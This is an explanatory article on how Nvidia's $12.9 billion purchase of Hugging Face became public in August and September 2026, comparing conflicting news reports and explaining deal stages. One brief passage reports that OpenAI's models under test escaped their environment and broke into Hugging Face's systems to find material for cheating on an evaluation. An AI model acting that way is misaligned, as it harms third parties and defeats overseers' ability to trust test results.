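# How Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face became public, August to September 2026

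## What were Nvidia and Hugging Face to each other before August 2026?

On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for sharing open AI models. The price was $12,930,300,000, a figure that Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, took from Nvidia's blog post. Unconfirmed reports of a possible sale had circulated since August 23, and the outlets that published them disagreed about whether a deal existed.

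Hugging Face and most of its users ran AI models on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested in Hugging Face in 2023. Nvidia reportedly offered to invest much more in 2025, but Hugging Face declined.

### What the two companies do

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw the images in video games. A GPU can do many simple calculations at once, and training or running an AI model consists largely of such calculations, so technology companies now fill whole data centers with GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to July 26, 2026, of which $89.0 billion came from its data center business. The other $7.2 billion came from a segment that covers gaming, robotics and PCs, according to the Free Press Journal.

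Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016, according to *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation* (Riley, 2026). The company, named after an emoji, started out with a chatbot. Its main product today is the Hugging Face Hub, a website where developers publish and download AI models and the datasets that go with them. Hugging Face says the Hub has more than 3 million models, a million datasets and 2 million small apps, many of which let visitors try a model in a web browser.

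The models on the Hub are "open", meaning that people can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on a machine they choose. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and don't get a copy of the model.

Anyone can browse and download the public models for free. The company earns its money from extras, which are listed in its documentation page *Billing*. Organizations subscribe for security features and control over who sees what. Individuals can buy a plan with more storage and higher usage limits. Private storage beyond the included allowance starts at $18 per terabyte a month. Hugging Face also rents out computing power, billed by use, to customers who want to run a model without owning the hardware. The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* (2026) put the top price at $80 an hour, for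 a cluster of eight Nvidia H100 chips. The same article describes storage as a fast-growing business and reports that in June 2026 the AI lab Arcee moved its data from Amazon's storage service to Hugging Face's in a multi-million dollar deal.

Hugging Face was still a small business, with about 250 employees. The summary of *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing*, a July 20 interview (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), lists among its topics the company's passing $100 million in annual recurring revenue, or annualized income from subscriptions and other repeat business. Riley was therefore not quite right to write in August that the company had never disclosed a revenue figure. At its summer pace, Nvidia took in $100 million in under two and a half hours.

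### Business ties and the 2023 investment

More activity on Hugging Face's Hub tends to increase demand for Nvidia's hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia nears $12.9 billion deal to buy open-source AI platform, Hugging Face*, points out that people who download open models usually run them on Nvidia GPUs. Hugging Face also runs its paid hosting on Nvidia chips, and its free service for app builders provides time on them. By 2026 Nvidia had a particular reason to care about that demand, because several of its largest customers, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, were developing their own chips.

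The companies had also built products together. In August 2023 Hugging Face began letting customers deploy models directly on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's computing service. A later joint product, Training Cluster as a Service, gives organizations on the Hub access to large groups of GPUs for a single training run. Nvidia has also published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the Hub and calls itself the site's largest contributor, Forlini reports.

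But Nvidia's competitors also used the Hub. Qualcomm, another chipmaker, had a partnership with Hugging Face to make models run efficiently on its hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered Hugging Face's tools through their clouds. Researchers upload their work for free partly because they see the site as neutral among vendors, and that could change if a chipmaker had too much influence over it.

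Nvidia was one of at least nine investors in Hugging Face's August 2023 funding round, along with three competing chip companies. On August 24, Hugging Face announced that it had raised $235 million on terms that valued the whole company at $4.5 billion. Salesforce's venture capital arm led the round. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants back $235M round for open-source AI startup Hugging Face* (2023) lists Google, Amazon and IBM among the other investors, as well as the chip companies Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that advised Nvidia, confirms Nvidia's part in the round.

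Two days before that round was announced, The Information, a technology news publication, reported that Hugging Face was seeking $200 million at a valuation of $4 billion, with Salesforce in the lead, according to a summary in SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Hugging Face hoping to raise millions from Salesforce* (2023). The Information had the lead investor right, but both sums were somewhat low. It was also the outlet that reported an agreed sale to Nvidia three years later. One earlier scoop is thin evidence of reliability, but it shows that the publication had learned of a Hugging Face transaction ahead of time once before, perhaps while the numbers were still changing.

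### The offer that Hugging Face refused

In January 2026, the Financial Times reported, according to Reuters, that Hugging Face had rejected a $500 million investment from Nvidia the previous year. The investment would have valued Hugging Face at $7 billion, more than 50% above its 2023 valuation.

Hugging Face's objection to the investment seems to have been about independence rather than price. According to Forlini's summary of the Financial Times story, the deal would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, and the founders wanted the platform to stay independent. Nolan gives the reason as a wish to avoid a single dominant investor. The Next Web's *Nvidia is reportedly in talks to buy Hugging Face for $12.9bn* calls it "a governance objection rather than a haggle over price", and adds that the company did not want the platform where everyone stores their models to be beholden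 to the company that sells everyone their chips.

At a valuation of $7 billion, Nvidia's $500 million would have bought about 7% of Hugging Face, on top of its shares from 2023. Nobody suggests that the total would have come near control. If the reported reason is accurate, the founders objected even to Nvidia having the largest voice among the minority investors. The August reports were surprising because a sale would give Nvidia all of the votes. A higher bid would not obviously have changed the founders' answer, since an owner who paid $13 billion would have more influence over the Hub than an investor who paid $500 million.

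The report that Hugging Face refused a $500 million offer from Nvidia comes from the Financial Times, and other outlets repeated it. Forlini writes that Delangue, in a briefing with reporters on September 3, did not confirm the offer and said that coverage of the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality" because Hugging Face never comments on it. Delangue did say that the company had received "quite a lot of offers for acquisitions" over the years and had turned them down. His remarks confirm that Hugging Face has generally refused buyers, but not the amount of Nvidia's offer or the founders' reasons for declining it.

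In his public remarks during 2026, Delangue gave little hint of a sale. He described Hugging Face as close to profitability, a statement Nolan links to a July 10 TechCrunch article. The Next Web also quotes him as saying that the company had "only recently started to touch" the money it raised three years earlier, and that it put "long-term sustainability" ahead of "short-term profits or fundraising maximization".

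The claim about the money fits what Delangue had said before. Hugging Face had raised $395 million by August 2023, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Hugging Face Valued at $4.5 Billion After Raising Funding*, and in November 2025 Delangue said about half of it was unspent. With roughly $200 million left, the company did not need a buyer to survive. Delangue also argued that competition rather than consolidation was essential for the AI industry, according to the summary of his interview with Jaffee and Puccini on July 20, about five weeks before the first report of a sale.

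The Next Web thought that a sale to Nvidia would almost completely reverse this stance, and took that as one reason to treat the August reports with care. That was fair at the time, though such remarks are weak evidence either way. A chief executive considering a sale will rarely say so in an interview, and a company can value long-term sustainability and still decide that a rich owner is the best way to get it.

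The two companies also seemed to be drawing closer. Earlier in 2026, Delangue and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, signed a letter urging the US government to support open models and not restrict them. More than twenty other companies also signed, but OpenAI declined.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it learned whose models were responsible.

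### How a company changes hands

The dispute over the August reports is about the stages of a company purchase, which everyday phrases such as "agreed to buy" often don't distinguish. An invented example makes the stages easier to tell apart.

Suppose a chain of bakeries wants to buy a flour mill. In March the two owners start to meet, and the chain's accountants look through the mill's books. At this stage the two sides are in **talks**, and neither has committed to a sale. On April 10 the owners agree on a price of $10 million and the other main terms. They now have an **agreement in principle**. The lawyers still have to write the contract, and they may find an old debt, or one owner may reject a clause. Until they sign, either side can normally still back out.

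On April 24 both owners sign a binding contract, called the **definitive agreement**. The old owner still owns the mill, because such contracts usually depend on conditions, and here the competition regulator has to approve the purchase first. It approves in September, and on October 1 the chain pays and takes over the mill. This step is called the **closing**. For the five months before it, the mill has run as a separate business under a contract of sale.

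In the two weeks between the handshake and the signing, two reporters could write accurate stories that seem to contradict each other. One talks to a manager at the bakery chain, who says the deal is done, and reports that the chain has agreed to buy the mill. The other talks to one of the mill's lawyers, who says nobody has signed anything, and reports that the sale could still fall through. "Agreed to buy" can describe either a handshake or a contract, and people often still speak of "talks" while the lawyers are drafting.

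The Information wrote that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, while Business Insider wrote that the talks had not yet produced a signed agreement. It is also possible that one of the reporters is wrong, or has a source whose latest information dates from April 8. The wording of the two stories will not settle that. It would help to know whether a contract exists, who has signed it and when, but in late August 2026 neither Nvidia nor Hugging Face was disclosing this.

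## How did the possible sale first come out?

On Sunday, August 23, 2026, the news site Business Insider reported that Hugging Face was exploring a sale that could value it at $13 billion or more, and was working with a bank to find out who might bid. Reuters' *Hugging Face exploring sale valuing it at US13 billion Business Insider says* attributes the story to "people familiar with the matter". Riley's summary for SiliconANGLE, published at 7:05 that evening, New York time, adds that the talks were early and that Business Insider named no bidder. Gizmodo's *Hugging Face Reportedly Wants to Be Acquired for About $13 Billion* pointed out the next day that Business Insider had not named the bank either.

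Hugging Face neither confirmed nor denied the story. It did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for comment on Sunday night, but that means very little because the request came outside regular business hours. On Monday, The Next Web's *Hugging Face explores a sale at a $13bn valuation* still had no comment from the company or its advisers. Business Insider's story was almost the only public evidence for a sale until late on August 26, when The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face.

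Some later accounts get the date wrong. In *Nvidia reportedly acquires AI project hosting platform Hugging Face for $12.9B*, Deutscher (2026) wrote on SiliconANGLE that the rumors first leaked on Monday, but Riley's story had run on the same site on Sunday evening. Reuters also gives Sunday, and Fortune (2026) writes that Business Insider broke the news "over the weekend". Most outlets picked the story up on Monday, which may explain the error. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Reportedly Stops Flirting With Hugging Face and Just Buys It* mentions its writer's report "on Monday that rumors were circulating", and a hurried reader could take Monday for the day they started. The error is small, but it matters because only three days separated the first report of a possible sale from the first report of an agreed one.

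### What it means to hire a bank

Companies that want to sell themselves often pay an investment bank to run the process. The bank draws up a list of potential buyers and calls them. Interested buyers usually sign a confidentiality agreement and receive a description of the business. Some then make rough, non-binding bids. The seller lets a few bidders examine its books and make firmer offers, then negotiates a contract with one of them.

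In the flour mill example, suppose the mill's owner hires a bank in February, a month before the first meeting with the bakery chain. The bank calls ten food companies. Six decline at once, three ask to see the accounts, and the bakery chain wants to discuss a price. A reporter who hears about the calls in February can accurately write that the mill is exploring a sale. The story would still be accurate if another company later outbid the chain, or if all ten lost interest and the owner kept the mill.

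If Business Insider's sources were right, Hugging Face's leaders were seriously considering a sale, since a company doesn't lightly let a bank tell its competitors and customers that it may be for sale. That was notable because they had reportedly refused an investment from Nvidia the year before. But readers could infer little from the bank's work about whether a sale would follow, and almost nothing about who the buyer would be.

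On Monday, The Next Web described the possible sale as "a process at the sounding-out stage rather than a deal in progress". It added that such exploratory work often ends in a large funding round instead. The article gives no figures, but a funding round was a reasonable guess. Hugging Face still had plenty of cash, its last official valuation was three years old, and new investors would have disrupted the company less than a new owner. When a bank asks potential buyers what they would pay, the company also gets a good idea of what price to set for investors.

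According to Riley, Business Insider named no bidder, but Nvidia could still have been deep in negotiations on August 23. A reporter may leave out a name because the sources don't know it, because they won't let the reporter use it, or because a second source hasn't confirmed it. The Next Web wrote that "no bidder has been identified", which could suggest that the bank had not found one yet, or only that none had been named publicly.

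It was also unclear whether the $13 billion was the price Hugging Face hoped for, the bank's estimate, or a sum a bidder had mentioned. Gizmodo took it as Hugging Face's goal. Begeek's *Les géants de l’IA se disputent Hugging Face* (2026) instead reports that buyers approached Hugging Face on the basis of that price or a higher one. A bidder's offer would be much better evidence of what the company could sell for than its owners' hopes.

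The people who know about a sale process may have reasons to publicize it. They include the company's managers, its larger shareholders, its bankers, and staff at every company the bankers have called. A seller can benefit from a report that others are interested at $13 billion, because it may hurry a hesitant bidder or attract a new one. A bidder would usually prefer less competition. The coverage doesn't show which of these people spoke to Business Insider. An interested source can still be telling the truth, but the possible motive is a reason not to treat an anonymous price as a neutral estimate.

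### Many articles, one set of sources

Reuters, Gizmodo, The Next Web and The Free Press Journal carried the story in English on Monday, August 24. Techzine's *Hugging Face considers sale at a valuation of 13 billion* and Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face envisage une vente qui l'évaluerait à 13 milliards de dollars* covered it in the European trade press. Channel Insider's *Hugging Face Reportedly Fields Acquisition Interest at $13B* (2026) followed on Tuesday, as did Begeek in France and Stegmüller's *Hugging Face* (2026) in Germany.

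All of these outlets credited Business Insider, and none cited its own source for the sale. Their articles were **relayed reports**, which repeat another outlet's finding without confirming it independently. Ten relayed reports are no better evidence than the original, because if Business Insider's sources were wrong, all ten were too. The Reuters article is the easiest to mistake for independent confirmation, since Reuters is known for its own reporting and other papers reprint its stories. For this article, Reuters asked Hugging Face for comment but otherwise summarized Business Insider, as the headline made clear.

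It is less clear whether TechCrunch had its own source. State of AI's *The Frontier Labs Ate Hugging Face's Future. $13 Billion Is What's Left* says that TechCrunch "confirmed the outlines Monday", but not what it confirmed or how. If TechCrunch did have its own source, there were two independent reports of a sale process by August 24. But Channel Insider, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting a day later, credits the sale story to Business Insider alone. It cites TechCrunch only for background on Delangue's earlier remarks about the company's finances and the Nvidia investment that Hugging Face had refused. A writer with a second source for the main claim would normally mention it, so TechCrunch probably relayed the story too, and State of AI probably used "confirmed" loosely.

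The Information did have its own reporting, at least on Hugging Face's finances. On August 26 the Reuters reporter Carlos Méndez wrote that The Information had put the company's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $150 million "earlier this week". The July interview with Delangue had mentioned only passing $100 million, so The Information probably got the higher number from someone with access to the company's finances. Such figures can circulate among investors at any time, so this doesn't confirm a sale. But they also go to bidders, and The Information's next big story about Hugging Face was about Nvidia.

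Some outlets changed the story slightly. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that Hugging Face wanted to be acquired, and Begeek wrote in its own that the giants of AI were fighting over the company. Both relied on Business Insider's story, which didn't name any AI giant. Begeek's article was more careful than its headline. It used the French conditional, which journalists use for unverified claims, and said that Hugging Face didn't seem to be in a hurry to sell. Techzine was more cautious throughout and stressed that there was an exploratory process but no signed agreement.

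### Why $13 billion seemed plausible

Reporters most often compared the possible sale with Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter. Stripe, a payments company, had agreed to the purchase on August 19, four days before Business Insider's story. OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 400 AI models through a single interface, Deutscher explains, and Hugging Face offers a similar service as part of its platform. Riley and Channel Insider put OpenRouter's reported price at about $7.5 billion, and the Free Press Journal puts it at around $8 billion. The Free Press Journal also attributes the comparison to Business Insider, so the other outlets may have taken it from there.

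Riley says the companies are alike because both sit between developers and model providers, and neither builds the most advanced models itself. The Free Press Journal's account of Business Insider's story says more broadly that investors were increasingly willing to pay premium prices for companies at the center of the AI ecosystem. The Next Web similarly argued that buyers had become more interested in AI infrastructure than in AI applications. On this theory, the owner of the infrastructure makes money regardless of which model succeeds.

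The OpenRouter deal made it more believable that somebody would pay $13 billion for Hugging Face, but it wasn't evidence that Hugging Face was for sale. The deal probably didn't prompt the sale process either, since four days is very little time to decide to sell a company, hire a bank and have it call potential buyers. More likely, the process was already under way and Stripe's purchase gave Hugging Face's bankers a convenient price to cite.

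Gizmodo instead compared Hugging Face to GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, which Microsoft bought for $7.5 billion in 2018. Hugging Face makes money in much the same way as GitHub. GitHub is probably the closer match, because developers use both sites mainly to publish their own work and find other people's. But the GitHub sale was eight years old, so it is a poor guide to prices in the AI market of 2026.

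The Next Web raised a difficulty that neither comparison addresses: a buyer with its own models to sell could make the site less valuable, because part of the site's value is its neutrality. Channel Insider made a similar point. The Next Web also listed burdens a buyer would take on. Researchers had found hundreds of malicious models and add-ons for AI agents on Hugging Face and another site, and a buyer would have to police three million models. The site's legal duties under the EU's AI Act were also still unclear.

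The coverage offered several possible reasons for selling in August 2026, though no source at the company endorsed any of them. Riley recalled Delangue saying in November 2025 that the industry was in an "LLM bubble" that might burst in 2026. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) A chief executive who believes that has a reason to sell while prices are high. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face had also recently asked OpenAI for $100 million toward its computing costs. A large technology company could easily cover such costs, but so could a new round of investment.

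Writers disagreed about whether the July break-in by OpenAI's models made it a good time to sell. Gizmodo joked that the timing was smart, because the attack had made Hugging Face famous among people who aren't developers. Channel Insider thought the attack complicated a sale, since a buyer would take on responsibility for the site's security. Neither outlet had evidence that the attack had changed any bidder's mind.

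### Salesforce and other possible buyers

No bidder had been named, so on August 24 The Next Web listed Nvidia, Google, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce as possible buyers. All five already owned shares in Hugging Face and had reasons to want control of the Hub. Nvidia turned out to be the buyer, but the list was an informed guess and did not come from anyone involved in the sale. Microsoft was not on the list, even though it already owned GitHub.

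Salesforce was named as an actual suitor on August 27, after The Information had reported the sale to Nvidia. Deutscher wrote that "it's believed" Nvidia began pursuing Hugging Face after Salesforce had expressed interest in a takeover, but did not say who believes this or why.

Interest from Salesforce would not have been surprising. Its venture capital arm had led Hugging Face's 2023 funding round, so it knew the business and was likely to hear early about a possible sale. But as a shareholder, Salesforce also stood to make money if another buyer paid a high price. Salesforce Ventures later welcomed Nvidia's purchase as the culmination of a decade of work by the three founders, but that statement does not show whether Salesforce had made a bid.

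There is slightly better evidence that some other company was interested before Nvidia. On August 27, CNBC cited The Information as reporting that the deal talks began after Hugging Face had received acquisition interest from "another suitor". CNBC's summary does not name that company. It could well be Salesforce, since Deutscher describes the same order of events, but the two articles can't be counted as independent confirmation, because Deutscher's also cites The Information's story and may have taken the sequence from there.

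An earlier approach from another company would help explain why outlets described Business Insider's story in two ways. Riley wrote that Hugging Face had hired a bank to look for buyers, while Fortune and Channel Insider wrote that it was "fielding" interest, as if the buyers had come first. Both can be true, because a company that receives an unexpected offer will often hire a bank to see whether anyone else would pay more. Huang's later statement that Delangue had come to him also fits, since another company may have already shown interest when Delangue went to Nvidia.

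## What did the two reports of August 26 say, and where did they conflict?

On the evening of Wednesday, August 26, 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Around the same time, Business Insider reported that the two companies were discussing a sale for more than $13 billion but had not signed an agreement. These were the first reports to name a bidder, and each seems to have relied on a single anonymous source. They disagreed mainly about how far the deal had progressed. Both could have been right if the companies had settled the terms but not yet signed the contract.

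### The Information's exclusive

Amir Efrati, Valida Pau and Phoebe Liu reported in The Information, which labeled the story an exclusive, that Nvidia "has agreed to buy" Hugging Face. They cited one source, "a person with knowledge of the agreement". They presented Hugging Face as a strategic asset at a time when developers of open models were trying to catch up with closed ones.

The phrase "has agreed to buy" doesn't make clear whether anyone had signed a contract. In their summaries of the story, Reuters, Fortune, The Next Web and TechSpot don't mention a signature either.

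The Information published the story at 6:26 pm Pacific time on Wednesday, August 26. That was 9:26 pm in New York, where Hugging Face is based, but already Thursday, August 27, in UTC (1:26 am) and in India (6:56 am). Business Standard's *Nvidia agrees to buy open source platform Hugging Face for $12.9 bn* (2026), an Indian summary of the report, appeared at 9:47 am local time on Thursday, when it was still Wednesday evening in California. Some later accounts therefore date the news to August 26 and others to August 27. American writers such as Deutscher usually give Wednesday, as does Kitson (2026) in *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, an Irish article from the following Monday.

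Nvidia had published its quarterly results earlier the same day. The Information had discussed them in a newsletter by 5:01 pm Pacific time, almost an hour and a half before the exclusive. Executives normally take analysts' questions soon after such results, so analysts had probably missed their chance to ask about an agreed purchase.

The reported price was about 86 times the $150 million in revenue that The Information had reported for Hugging Face earlier in the week. According to The Next Web, revenue had been roughly $100 million two months earlier.

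The Next Web calls the $150 million "annual revenue", but Méndez and TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) call it annualized. A company that takes in $12.5 million in one month has annualized revenue of $150 million, even if it made much less in each of the previous eleven. If Hugging Face had grown as fast as these figures suggest, its revenue over the past year was well below $150 million, and the price was more than 86 times that revenue.

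Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia Reportedly Acquiring Hugging Face For $12.9 Billion*, a longer summary of the exclusive, mentions that Hugging Face sells cloud services for running AI models and helps developers adapt their models to different types of server chips. Under Nvidia's ownership, that would include helping developers use chips made by Nvidia's competitors.

Some coverage went further and described the purchase as Nvidia's way back into the cloud business, an idea that seems to come from other outlets. SentiSense's *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion* credits it to TechCrunch, which pointed out that Nvidia had wound down much of DGX Cloud. Nolan made a similar argument in Fortune and added that Hugging Face could help Nvidia use spare capacity from computing deals it had guaranteed for customers.

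Pau discussed the story on Thursday with Akash Pasricha, the host of TITV, The Information's weekday streaming program. The episode's description refers to "Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion". "Plan" sounds less settled than "agreement", but it isn't good evidence that the reporters had become less sure, because the episode's title calls the deal a "buy" and such descriptions are rarely worded with legal precision. The description links to the original exclusive and doesn't mention a second source or a signed contract.

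### Business Insider's report of talks

Business Insider described a less advanced deal. According to both Nolan and The Next Web, it reported that the companies were still negotiating and had not signed an agreement, and that the deal might collapse. Gizmodo quotes it as describing "a deal that would value Hugging Face at more than $13 billion". TechSpot adds that the companies had held "serious talks".

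Business Insider's August 23 story about Hugging Face exploring a sale cited "people" familiar with the matter. The later report of Nvidia's interest apparently had only one source. Open Source For You's *Nvidia Reportedly Targets $13B Hugging Face Acquisition* attributes it to "a person familiar with the talks", and TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to buy Hugging Face in $13 billion blockbuster AI deal* also mentions a single unnamed source.

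TechRadar reported that the two companies had been in contact for "the past couple of weeks". If so, Nvidia was already talking to Hugging Face when Business Insider published its first story on August 23, which named no bidder. Open Source For You's summary places the discussions "in recent weeks", which is consistent with this.

The summaries of Business Insider's report differ in how they describe the price and the talks. TechRadar gives the price as $12.9 billion, while the other summaries say Business Insider reported more than $13 billion. TechRadar probably took the lower figure from The Information's story. AInauten's *Nvidia Discussed Buying AI Startup Hugging Face, Insider Says* uses the phrase "held talks". This is probably a loose use of the past tense rather than a sign that the talks had ended, since talks that could still fall apart must still be going on.

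### Which report came first

Business Insider may have published first, but the available times don't settle it. The best clue is Feedbagel's *Why Nvidia’s Acquisition of Hugging Face Would Reshape Open-Source AI* (2026), which lists headlines on the story with their ages. The oldest headlines with a stated age were 20 hours old and came from three radio stations that carried a summary of Business Insider's report. A newsletter with the headline "NVIDIA buys HuggingFace for $13B" was 19 hours old, and the oldest headline with the phrase "agrees to buy" was 18 hours old.

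That order is consistent with Business Insider publishing first, but the ages are those of copies and summaries, not the original reports, and Feedbagel gives no age for several of the articles it lists. The one-hour gap between the radio stations' summaries and the newsletter is also weak evidence. If the newsletter relied on The Information, it must have gone out after 6:26 pm Pacific time, possibly by several hours. The radio stations' summaries could then also have appeared after The Information's story.

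The "exclusive" label doesn't show which report came first either, because The Information could fairly claim to be the first to report an agreed purchase even if Business Insider had reported the talks an hour earlier.

How to interpret the disagreement depends on which report came first. If Business Insider published first, its reporters may have known less, or the deal may have advanced before the other report appeared. If they published second, they had probably seen a competitor's report of an agreed deal and still wrote that there was no signed agreement. That would look more like a deliberate correction and would deserve more weight.

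### The reports side by side

| Claim | The Information | Business Insider | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Nvidia | Nvidia | No |
| Price | $12.9 billion | More than $13 billion | Yes, but a small one |
| Status | Nvidia "has agreed to buy" | In talks, with no signed agreement; could still fall apart | Depends on what "agreed" means |
| Source | One person "with knowledge of the agreement" | Apparently one person "familiar with the talks" | No |

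The two reported prices, $12.9 billion and more than $13 billion, conflict, but they could differ by less than 1%, and there are several ordinary explanations. Business Insider's source may have known an earlier figure from the negotiations, or one source may have counted something the other left out, such as payments to employees. Business Insider had also reported a value of $13 billion or more on August 23, and its source may have been repeating what Hugging Face hoped to get rather than what Nvidia had offered.

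The Information's figure of $12.9 billion was more specific, which suggests that its source had seen the terms or had spoken to someone who had. The price that NVIDIA announced on September 3, $12,930,300,000, rounds to the same figure. This supports the view that the source knew the price, but it doesn't show that the companies had a binding agreement on August 26, because buyers and sellers often agree on a price before they sign anything.

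The phrases that describe the sources can also mislead, because they reflect each outlet's view of the deal and don't add evidence for it. A reporter who believes there is an agreement will naturally describe a source as "with knowledge of the agreement", while one who believes there are only talks will write "familiar with the talks". The same lawyer could appear under either description, so the first phrase doesn't show that a source is better informed, even though it sounds that way.

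### Could both reports have been true?

The reports are compatible if, on Wednesday night, Nvidia and Hugging Face had agreed in principle but not yet signed. That would leave only the small difference in price to explain. Gizmodo seems to have read the reports this way, since it combined them into one account of a deal that was "still being finalized".

Other possibilities remain. If the companies had signed before Business Insider published, its report was wrong on the most important point. If Business Insider published first and the companies signed before The Information's report, Business Insider's report was accurate but soon out of date. If the companies were still bargaining over the main terms, The Information reported the deal too early.

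Some summaries make the conflict look sharper than it was. TechRadar writes that the companies were "yet to reach an agreement", which would rule out even an agreement in principle. But The Next Web, Fortune, TechSpot and SentiSense all specify that the companies had not yet signed an agreement, so TechRadar's version is probably a loose paraphrase. In the other direction, Nolan writes that The Information's source knew of the deal's "successful conclusion", which suggests a finished contract, while the exclusive itself refers only to "the agreement".

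Business Insider's warning that the deal could fall apart also gives little information about how the negotiations were going. Reporters routinely add such a warning to stories about unsigned deals, and it is true of all of them. None of the summaries mentions a specific obstacle, such as a dispute over the price or a competing offer, so the warning is best understood as meaning only that the deal had not been signed.

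A later Bloomberg report makes it less likely that the companies had already signed on August 26. According to AskFuzz's summary, one person told Bloomberg that Nvidia could agree to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion as soon as that week, but that the timing and details could still change. Bloomberg's description of "advanced talks" is also closer to Business Insider's account of where the deal stood. The price matched the one in The Information's story, so the companies had probably settled it by August 26.

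An agreement in principle is therefore the most likely explanation, although it requires reading "has agreed to buy" loosely. Many readers will take that phrase to mean a binding contract, and reporters know this. If the companies had settled only the price and main terms, "has agreed in principle to buy" would have been clearer and would have removed most of the apparent contradiction with Business Insider.

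### What one anonymous source is worth

Reporters normally know who their anonymous sources are, even though readers don't. They can judge whether a source is in a position to know, ask how the source learned the information, and compare the answer with what they have heard elsewhere. They also risk their reputation if the story is wrong. A single-source report from an experienced newsroom is therefore much better evidence than an anonymous post online, even though both come from one unnamed person.

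The Information had also learned of Hugging Face's funding round in 2023 before it was announced, though its figures were somewhat low. On Sunday, August 23, it reported that Nvidia was expanding its stake in the AI search company Perplexity, so its reporters seem to have had good sources on Nvidia's investments that week.

A well-placed source can know one part of a deal and not another. "A person with knowledge of the agreement" could be a lawyer drafting the contract, who would know exactly who had signed. It could also be an investor in Hugging Face, who might know exactly how much the shares would sell for but have only a vague idea of how much paperwork remained. Such an investor would give a reporter an accurate price and an unreliable account of the deal's status, which would explain the differences between the two reports quite well.

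Sources may also have reasons to describe a deal as more or less complete than it is. Someone who wants the sale to happen may call it agreed to discourage other bidders. A competing bidder would rather people knew that nobody had signed, since there is still time to make an offer. Nothing in the coverage shows that either source had such a motive.

Together, the two reports were stronger evidence than either one alone only if their sources were different people. Suppose a source of this kind is wrong about the buyer one time in five. Two unconnected sources would both be wrong one time in 25, and they would both name the same wrong company even less often. If the same person spoke to both outlets, the chance of error would still be one in five. The different prices and descriptions of the deal's status suggest two people, since one person would probably have given both outlets the same details.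 But one person could also have spoken to them at different times, or the outlets could have understood the same remarks differently.

This support applies only to the points on which the reports agreed. A reader on Wednesday night had good reason to believe that Nvidia was seriously trying to buy Hugging Face for close to $13 billion. The two sides had probably also settled most of the main terms, though the evidence for this came mostly from The Information. It was still unclear whether they had signed a contract, because one outlet said they had not and the other had not clearly said they had.

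It was too soon to infer an answer to that question from the companies' silence, since Méndez notes that Reuters had asked both for comment outside business hours. There was also no reason to expect a regulatory filing that night, because US rules generally give a listed company four business days to report an important new contract. Even if Nvidia had signed on August 26, it would have had until September 1 to file.

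The deal had not yet closed, and neither report implied that Nvidia already owned Hugging Face. TechSpot wrote that Hugging Face would become Nvidia's largest completed takeover if the deal closed at the stated price. The largest until then was the networking company Mellanox, which Nvidia bought for $7 billion in 2020.

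## How was the unconfirmed deal described while the companies stayed silent?

From August 27 to September 2, 2026, news outlets described the deal in terms that ranged from "in talks" to "has reportedly bought". Most of their writers had no new information and used different verbs for the same two reports from August 26. The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, while Business Insider reported that the companies were still negotiating. Bloomberg added its own reporting in the week of August 31. Nvidia and Hugging Face neither confirmed nor denied the reports. Their silence was to be expected if the deal was real, but for the first few days it did not help establish whether anyone had signed a contract.

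### From two reports to many headlines

Writers who relied on The Information usually kept its verb. An early example is Tech.eu's *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9BN, says report* (2026), published about seven hours after the exclusive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, report claims* uses "to buy", headline shorthand for a future purchase, and discusses what Nvidia would gain "if the report is accurate". The news agency AFP wrote that Nvidia was "set to buy" the company, in a story carried by the Irish site TechCentral.ie.

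Other writers led with Business Insider's version. The Next Web used "in talks" in its headline, as did The American Bazaar in *Nvidia in talks to acquire Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX wrote in *Bericht: Nvidia will Hugging Face in Milliardendeal kaufen* (2026) that Nvidia was negotiating. The German "will" in that headline means "wants to", so an English speaker could easily mistake it for a firmer claim.

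TechSpot ("closes in on"), PYMNTS (*Nvidia Nearing $13 Billion Deal For AI Startup Hugging Face*) and Jordan News (*Nvidia Nears $12.9B Hugging Face Acquisition*) took a position between the two reports. "Nears" contradicts The Information, because a company that is nearing a deal hasn't made one yet. The word also suggests that little remains to be settled, which goes somewhat beyond Business Insider's warning that the talks could still collapse.

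Jordan News then attributed the description "nearing" to The Information itself. It also described The Information's source, a person "with knowledge of the agreement", as a person familiar with "the negotiations". Anyone who read only that sentence in Jordan News would not have learned that The Information had reported an agreement.

Unlike other summaries, the same article says Business Insider reported that no agreement had been signed "as of Wednesday evening". If that phrase comes from Business Insider and not from the person who summarized it, Business Insider's information was recent, and its source is less likely to have simply been a few days behind The Information's.

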